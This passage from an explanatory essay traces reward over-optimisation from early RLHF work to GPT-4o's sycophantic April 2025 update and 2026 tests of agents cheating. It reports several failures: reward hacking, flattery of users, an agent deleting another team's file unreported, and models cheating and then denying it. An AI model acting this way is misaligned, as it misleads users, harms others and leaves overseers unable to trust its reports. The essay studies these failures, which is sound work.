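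P2 Bot's Receiver also learned from comparisons, but it could get most of them right by matching topics. The two summaries compared in RLHF are usually about the same thing, so the reward model has to learn finer distinctions. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

### Copying that labellers liked

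A year earlier, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had tried RLHF on GPT-2, with labellers choosing the best of four outputs. With only 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories cheerfully, and 88% of the time labellers preferred its continuations to those of the original model.

The model learned to summarise by copying. It took 98% of the sentences in its news summaries whole from the articles, and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries whole from the posts. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles and 96% of the posts. The copied summaries were accurate, but the researchers had wanted a model that could summarise in its own words. They suspect that labellers, who were told to penalise inaccuracy, often just checked for copying because it was quick. A researcher and a labeller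 picked the same summary of a Reddit post only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% for random guessing.

The reward model had probably learned the labellers' preferences quite well, but those preferences differed from the researchers' own. For their next project, Stiennon and colleagues trained the labellers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

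Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without the KL penalty, using a classifier of product reviews as the reward for cheerfulness. The model gave two nearly identical continuations of one story, both beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The repeated words are much like the "hunting hunting" reply from Mesgar and colleagues' consistency-only chatbot.

A programming error reversed the reward but left in place the penalty that kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the story was about. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished. The penalty kept the text fluent, but it could not correct a reward that favoured the wrong output.

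### True quality rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effects of over-optimising a learned reward by training several versions of their model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, labellers liked them less even though the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

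The most heavily optimized model in this experiment wrote strange summaries. One, for a man who wants to take up gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Others, about a landlord, a girlfriend and an employee, also use "stubbornly" and end with "pls halp". The summaries still convey roughly what each post was about.

To study this effect in detail, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a large reward model, because human comparisons were too expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then trained a language model against a small reward model and used the gold model to measure true quality. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, true quality follows

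$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much quality training gains at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the gain wears off. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It falls back to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. With made-up values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.4 for $\beta$, the curve looks like this:

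| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped once there were at least about 2,000. Training a larger language model did not make the problem worse, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

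The KL penalty did no better than stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, true quality was the same with or without the penalty. If this holds for persona chatbots, Xu and colleagues lost little by stopping early instead of adding a penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

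For true quality to fall, the model has to start writing outputs for which the score no longer tracks quality as it did before. For example, if longer answers were better in the labelled data, the reward model may keep favouring length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen models write very long answers for this reason. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the score would be real on average, so true quality would keep rising, though more slowly than the score.

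One remedy is to collect new labels as the model changes. Suppose researchers divide the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

In theory, retraining therefore adds $\beta d \log k$, but Gao and colleagues did not test this formula. Ziegler and colleagues had retrained their reward model 19 times during training. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting model's output 64% of the time over output from a model whose reward model was trained only once. Song and colleagues' consistency judge never received new labels for retraining, whereas RLHF includes collecting them.

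Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a model directly on recorded comparisons. The results, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula. Shea and Yu's chatbots had likewise learned from recorded replies to overdo their personas.

Gao and colleagues treat the gold model as the truth in all their results. They point out that people can also prefer outputs that only appear good, which their experiment does not capture.

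### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

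ChatGPT's training combined reward signals for whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably increased sycophancy further, because it can favour agreeable answers.

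A weighted sum of reward signals can favor flattery even if none of the signals is wrong. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. The main signal scores a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.8. These numbers are made up, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
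| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Once the weight passes one third, training favours flattery. *Generating Persona-Consistent Dialogue Responses Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier version of Mesgar and colleagues' paper, argued that a weighted sum keeps a chatbot from becoming biased towards any one of its sub-rewards, but whether it does depends entirely on the weights.

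OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of those required before a release measured sycophancy. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results over those impressions and released the update.

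The user trial was a poor check because it shared a weakness with the reward. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, a model trained partly on their approval will do well in a trial that measures that approval. Mesgar and colleagues' automatic measure of consistency had the same weakness.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report testing it by retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The model's standing instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI's first remedy was to edit these instructions, but that does not show they were the cause, because an edit can also reduce flattery that came from training.

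The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that the company's description of how its models should behave has a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI had this goal in writing but did not check for sycophancy before release.

### Cheating agents and effusive replies in 2026

The best recent figures on reward hacking come from agents, which carry out tasks rather than just converse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report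 it.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

These tests show that reward hacking is still common in some models and rare in others. They do not measure how often a chatbot flatters users, and a model that seldom cheats on tasks might still flatter them.

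Gandhi and colleagues' 2026 experiment, in which a model's replies became effusive, is closer to conversation. But the model was small and its reward did not come from people, so the experiment provides little evidence of how common such behaviour is in the chatbots people use.

### What recurred and what changed

| | Persona rewards | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What the score missed | Relevance, repetition, the partner's needs | Summaries in the model's own words; candour |
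| Terms that designers added | Fluency, coherence, repetition | A fixed penalty for text that did not end properly; several signals in one sum |
| What kept the language natural | Frozen generators, supervised updates, fluency scores | A KL penalty |
| What the model overdid | Persona facts, questions | Copying, length, agreement |
| Where the score came from | A formula or a classifier for one quality | People's overall preferences |

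The persona-trained models and the chatbots trained on human feedback were most alike in overdoing what their rewards measured, which was good in moderation. People mention their hobbies when they get to know each other, and users like supportive answers. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first statement, that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. The terms added to the rewards were less alike. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any story continuation without a full stop in the right place, but this was a minor fix. They relied on the KL penalty to keep the stories coherent and on topic, whereas Mesgar and colleagues had needed three separate sub-rewards to do this.

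Learning the reward from preferences makes its flaws harder to predict. Readers can work out from Song and colleagues' formula that putting a persona fact in every reply would score best, but they can't find a preference for length by inspecting a reward model's billions of parameters. Stiennon and colleagues had to test for one. They had people make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. When the edit shortened the summary, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

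Fluency does not cleanly separate the failures of persona chatbots from those of later chatbots. Shea and Yu's chatbot was fluent when it confessed to eating pizza, while Stiennon and colleagues' over-trained summaries were nearly unreadable. GPT-4o's failure was hard to see because many people enjoyed it. Someone who hears about pizza for the sixth time gets annoyed and gives the chatbot a low rating, but someone whose bad idea is praised may press thumbs-up. Human ratings therefore work well for detecting chatbots that talk too much about themselves, but poorly for detecting excessive agreement.

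Pleasing the user was new compared with the persona systems, but Jaques and colleagues had already rewarded chatbots for it in 2019.

### Who cited whom

The early RLHF papers did not build on the persona work. Ziegler and colleagues published in September 2019, before the 2020 papers by Song, Liu and Mesgar and their colleagues. Bao and colleagues' paper was already out, but Ziegler and colleagues do not cite it. The dialogue research they cite is about learning from people's reactions or corrections. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues cited none of the persona papers by Bao, Liu and Mesgar. Neither their review of related work nor Gao and colleagues' review describes a reward for keeping to a persona.

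RLHF took an important technique, the KL penalty, from chatbot research, though the chatbots in that research had no personas. Ziegler and colleagues say they follow Jaques and colleagues in using the penalty, and Stiennon and colleagues credit the same 2019 dialogue paper.

Iryna Gurevych, a co-author of Mesgar and colleagues' persona paper, had also worked on learning rewards for summaries from human ratings. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI count that work among the closest to their own, and they also cite a 2019 summarisation paper by Gurevych, Mesgar and others. They therefore knew of this group, but for its work on summaries.

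Work on human feedback may have influenced persona-consistency research in one respect. Stiennon and colleagues open their paper by describing a "misalignment" between supervised training and what its designers want. They write that one cause is that the loss does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. The final version of Mesgar and colleagues' paper, from February 2021, makes the same argument about persona facts. Two passages in its introduction closely resemble Stiennon and colleagues' wording, though it cites neither OpenAI paper.

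The earlier version of the persona paper lacks this passage. Its introduction says only that the supervised loss has no signal for persona consistency. Because the passage appears only in the later version, it probably follows Stiennon and colleagues, although both groups could have used an existing description of the problem.

Any such influence affected how Mesgar and colleagues explained the problem, but not their method. The earlier version already has the same four sub-rewards and weights, and the warning about chatbots that just repeat their persona.

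### The same failures without a persona or a chatbot

The resemblance between the two literatures is weak evidence of a connection, because much the same thing happens whenever a program optimises text for an imperfect score. In 2015, before any of the persona systems existed, Ranzato and colleagues saw one measure of their headlines improve while another got worse. Ziegler and colleagues quote a 2017 summarisation paper's conclusion that optimising a single score such as ROUGE "can be detrimental to the model quality". Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries chosen for their ROUGE score stopped improving sooner, and at a lower quality, than those chosen by the team's reward model. They also cite similar behaviour in robots.

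This failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-$n$, in which an unchanged model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. True quality again rose and then fell, this time following $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Nie and colleagues' contradiction detector had failed in the same way.

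The general pattern can therefore be explained without assuming that one line of work influenced the other. Someone who knew only the headline experiments could have predicted that a chatbot rewarded for approval would overdo something. The persona experiments make it easier to guess that it would overdo pleasing people. Their chatbots overdid whatever the judge could detect most easily, such as a word from the persona or a question mark, and what a thumbs-up shows most easily is that a person is pleased. This is an argument by analogy, and Jaques and colleagues' friendly chatbots support it more directly than any persona system does.
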